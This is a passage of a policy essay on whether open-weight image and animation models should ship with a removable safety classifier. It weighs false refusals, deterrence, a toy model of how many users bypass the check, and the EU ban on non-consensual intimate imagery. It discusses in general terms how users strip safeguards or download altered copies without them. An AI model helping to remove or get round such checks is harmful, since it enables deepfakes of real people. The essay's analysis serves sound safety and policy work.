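Suppose a studio runs a folder of 10,000 drawings through the program overnight, and somebody has left 40 photographs of the voice actors in it. With a miss rate of 5%, the check stops about 38 of them. Nobody at the studio wanted videos of the actors, so nobody had a reason to remove the check. But people who make a video by accident rarely deceive anyone with it, so the benefit of preventing these accidents is probably small for the animation program. It is larger for an image generator that children use, because an explicit picture can upset a child even if nobody meant to produce it.

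Deterrence matters more for the animation program, but it's also less reliable there. Concordia AI and Z.AI divide the people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. Ordinary users don't alter the weights themselves, but they use published bypass tools and can download a copy from which a professional team has already removed the safeguards. Their lack of skill therefore protects the public only until somebody releases such a copy.

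Even after someone publishes a copy of the model without the classifier, a teenager who wants to embarrass a classmate still has to find that copy and trust a file from a stranger. Some will lose interest. Those who carry on will find it harder to claim that they didn't know about the restriction.

The benefit to other developers could last longest. A company that builds a website on the downloaded model can run the check on its own server, where its customers can't remove it. But many companies may not bother. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes tests by AI Forensics, a European watchdog. Seven of nine top image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in response to a plain prompt, and only 3% had any moderation, though the 3% must refer to a larger group, since even one tool in nine would be 11%. It is unclear from these figures whether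 the tools' makers removed a check or never had one. A ready-made check would mainly help makers who left moderation out because building it was too much work.

If many companies adopt the same check, their products will share its mistakes. A photograph in profile that gets past one website will probably get past the others too.

### What it costs

False refusals mostly affect people the check isn't meant to stop. Somebody determined to fake a video removes the check, while the illustrator who can't edit the program has about one drawing a week wrongly refused. In *Preventing AI Misuse*, an overview from the time of GPT-4, Clifford suggested that some safeguards on the models of that period might not be worth such a burden on users.

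The developer could add an official off switch for the illustrator, but the teenager could use it too. Raising the threshold may be a better compromise. In the earlier invented example, the highest threshold raised the miss rate from 5% to 20% but cut wrong refusals to a tenth. The check would still stop most casual attempts, and fewer honest users would have a reason to look for a copy without it.

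A removable check can also give false assurance. The maker of a children's drawing app might have assumed that Stable Diffusion's filter blocked violence, which it did not. The model's developer can be misled too, and release a model that would have seemed too dangerous without a check. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend estimating the "safety gap", the difference in dangerous capabilities between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. They cite evidence that this gap widens as models grow. The gap is easy to measure when the check is separate, because the developer only has to test the base model without it.

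Careful documentation can prevent much of this false assurance, at least among people who read it. It also helps with the complaint that a check hides what it blocks. Users of a compiled program see only refusals, so a developer could quietly add caricatures of a president to the refused class. If the developer publishes a definition of that class, outsiders can submit caricatures to test whether the program follows the definition.

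### How the answer depends on the harm

Suppose N people each want to animate one photograph of a stranger. A share s of them use a copy without the check, either by removing it or by downloading somebody else's version. The rest make one attempt each, and the check has a miss rate of m. Then

> unwanted videos = N × [s + (1 − s)m]

Now suppose that n people want to use a biology model to cause a catastrophe, and that one success is enough. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that anyone who gets past the check succeeds, and that their chances are independent. Then

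> chance of a catastrophe = 1 − [(1 − s)(1 − m)]ⁿ

The table assumes a miss rate of 5% in both cases, with 10,000 people in the first and 10 in the second. These numbers and the shares of people who avoid the check are illustrative. Without a check, there would be 10,000 unwanted videos in the first case, and a catastrophe would be certain in the second.

| Assumed share who avoid the check | Unwanted videos | Videos prevented | Chance of a catastrophe |
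|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 595 | 94% | 46% |
| 10% | 1,450 | 86% | 79% |
| 50% | 5,250 | 48% | More than 99.9% |
| 90% | 9,050 | 10% | Almost 100% |

If half of the users avoid the check, it still prevents nearly half of the videos, but it does almost nothing to prevent the catastrophe. The lower rows are also more realistic for the catastrophe, because people planning one are much more likely to bother to remove a check than people playing a joke.

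The example also shows that a check with a higher miss rate can prevent more harm if fewer users avoid it. If wrong refusals annoyed 30% of users into avoiding a stricter check with a 5% miss rate, there would be 3,350 unwanted videos. If only 10% avoided a more lenient check with a 20% miss rate, there would be 2,800.

But counting people can make the check look too effective. Suppose the 1% who avoid it make 100 videos each, and everybody else wants only one. There would be 19,900 videos without the check and 10,495 with it, so it would prevent 47% of them instead of 94%. Some videos also do more harm than others. A fake of a candidate on the eve of an election could mislead millions of people, and whoever makes it will probably find a way around the check. The check is more useful against fake videos made as cruel jokes at school.

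The developer can't easily find out the real value of s, because a downloaded program normally sends no record of its use. The AI Forensics figures cover toolmakers and 10a Labs' counts cover the altered models available, so neither measures how many users remove a check. To estimate how much harm the check prevents, the developer would also have to count people who switch to a rival program that never had one. If several such programs already exist, releasing this one adds less harm, but its check also prevents less harm.

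Concordia AI and Z.AI set a stricter standard for release. They recommend fully open release only if the remaining risk is broadly acceptable for both the base model and altered versions, including those without safeguards. This is a sensible rule for harms that one person can cause. Clifford similarly suggests that sufficiently dangerous models may have to wait for better safeguards. A developer could host such a model instead. A removable check in the download might stop a few careless users, but it shouldn't change the decision about whether to release the model.

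### What conferences and licences ask for

Some institutions already encourage developers to ship filters. The paper checklist for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, lists safety filters as one possible safeguard for releasing models with a high risk of misuse. A researcher who ships a removable check can therefore cite an accepted practice, though the checklist doesn't show how well any particular filter works.

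Some licences for image models require whoever deploys the model to run content filters, which gives companies a legal reason to keep the check.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, doubt that licences can do much to prevent misuse of open-weight models. Their example is the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence prohibited. Concordia AI and Z.AI also note that altered versions of a model on hosting platforms don't reliably keep the original's terms of use.

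### The EU ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

The European Union has made safeguards part of the test for whether a developer may release certain AI systems. Its ban on systems that produce intimate imagery of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide annual turnover, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

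The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the legal text. It prohibits placing a system on the market or putting it into service in two situations:

- Producing the banned material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design makes that material "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without requiring significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse.

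Whether a general-purpose image generator is legal can therefore depend on its safeguards. Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus* (2026), a law firm's advice to its clients, recommends that providers of these generators prioritize filtering training data, classifying inputs and outputs, and moderating content.

The articles of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) don't mention checks that users can remove, but its explanatory recitals help. Recital 12 lists content classification and filtering among the possible safeguards. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, and that assessment must include "reasonably foreseeable circumvention of the preventive measures without significant technical modification".

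A removable check can count towards the developer's defence, but much depends on whether removing it is a "significant technical modification", which the amendments don't define. If a user can turn the check off in a menu or delete one line of open code, the change would be hard to call significant, and the check would probably help the developer little. The developer has a better argument if removing the check from a compiled program takes weeks of reverse engineering.

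That argument may weaken once a copy without the check is easy to download, because the user no longer has to modify anything. But whoever published the copy has arguably released a different system and may be responsible for it.

A restriction in the base model may offer a stronger defence than a separate check. If the developer kept nudity out of the training data and the model can't produce it, a user who wants it has to train the model further. That sounds more like a significant modification. But further training may cost very little, and it's unclear from the wording whether cost matters. The Commission's guidelines may clarify this. The Brussels Times reports that drafts are open for comment until 8 January 2027.

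Developers also have duties after release. When people get around a safeguard, the European Union's recital calls for corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and how the developer distributed it, such as through an open-source release. A developer who can't recall downloaded copies could still publish a better check and ask hosting companies to take down versions with the check removed.

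In April 2026, before the text was final, AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that developers should not be liable when others misuse their systems or break the safeguards, as long as the developers take appropriate precautions and the systems don't explicitly facilitate such images. The final text gives developers only part of this protection, because whether their precautions were adequate depends partly on foreseeable circumvention.

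The ban also may not apply to weights released without a program. In the blog post *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, the Swedish commentator Alexandersson (2026) notes that the AI Act's usual exemption for open-source software doesn't cover banned systems. But the ban concerns AI systems, and he thinks it isn't obvious that weights alone count as one. If they don't, a developer who releases bare weights might escape a ban that applies to a complete program with a weak check. That would give developers a reason to leave the check out.

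The rules for using a system, by contrast, prohibit a deployer (roughly, an organisation or professional using the system) from using it for the purpose of producing the banned material. If the studio removed the animation check because the check kept refusing drawings, it wouldn't break this ban, but it would if it then used the altered program to make intimate imagery of an actor without the actor's consent.

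The ban probably doesn't cover the animation program as described so far, because a video of somebody talking and turning their head isn't intimate imagery. Even animating an existing nude photograph of an adult wouldn't count as banned manipulation if the video exposed no more of the body and didn't alter any sexual activity shown. But if the developer let users add written directions, the program might be able to undress people, and the safeguards would then matter legally.

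Effective enforcement may take time. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) reported in June that many national authorities still lacked the legal powers they needed. A check that satisfies the law also covers only part of the animation developer's concerns, since a fake video of a fully clothed stranger can still ruin that person's reputation.

### What to disclose

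A developer who ships a removable check should state plainly that it is separate from the model, that users can remove it, and what the base model does without it. The developer should also describe the check's scope, error rates and known failures, and give a contact for reports.

Error rates are useful only if the developer also describes the test, including the kinds of picture, the number of each kind and the classifier's threshold. The developer should also report the false-refusal rate, because the illustrator needs it to decide whether the program is practical. For systems that the EU ban might cover, such tests could also help the developer show that the safeguard "demonstrably" reduces the banned material, as the recital requires.

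Known failures matter most to companies that build on the model. The AI Act has a related duty for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category. When another company takes over as the provider, the original provider generally has to pass on known limitations and failure modes, according to the Future of Life Institute's text. The animation developer could do the same voluntarily. Özcan and colleagues report that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models also encourages clear documentation and warnings for companies that use or build on them.

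With invented figures, the note in the animation program's download might read:

> This program includes a separate check that refuses photographs in which a real person's face is large enough to animate. It does not refuse lifelike paintings. In tests at the default threshold, it missed 4% of 2,000 frontal portraits and 19% of 500 profiles, and wrongly refused 0.3% of 10,000 permitted pictures, mostly waxworks. Users can remove the check, and the model will then animate photographs of real people. It should not be the only safeguard in another product.

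The contact address should be open to people who have never used the program, because the person in a fake video may be the first to learn that the check failed. The developer can't delete the video from somebody else's computer, but can find out whether the check missed the photograph or somebody had removed the check. Retraining would help only if the check missed the photograph.
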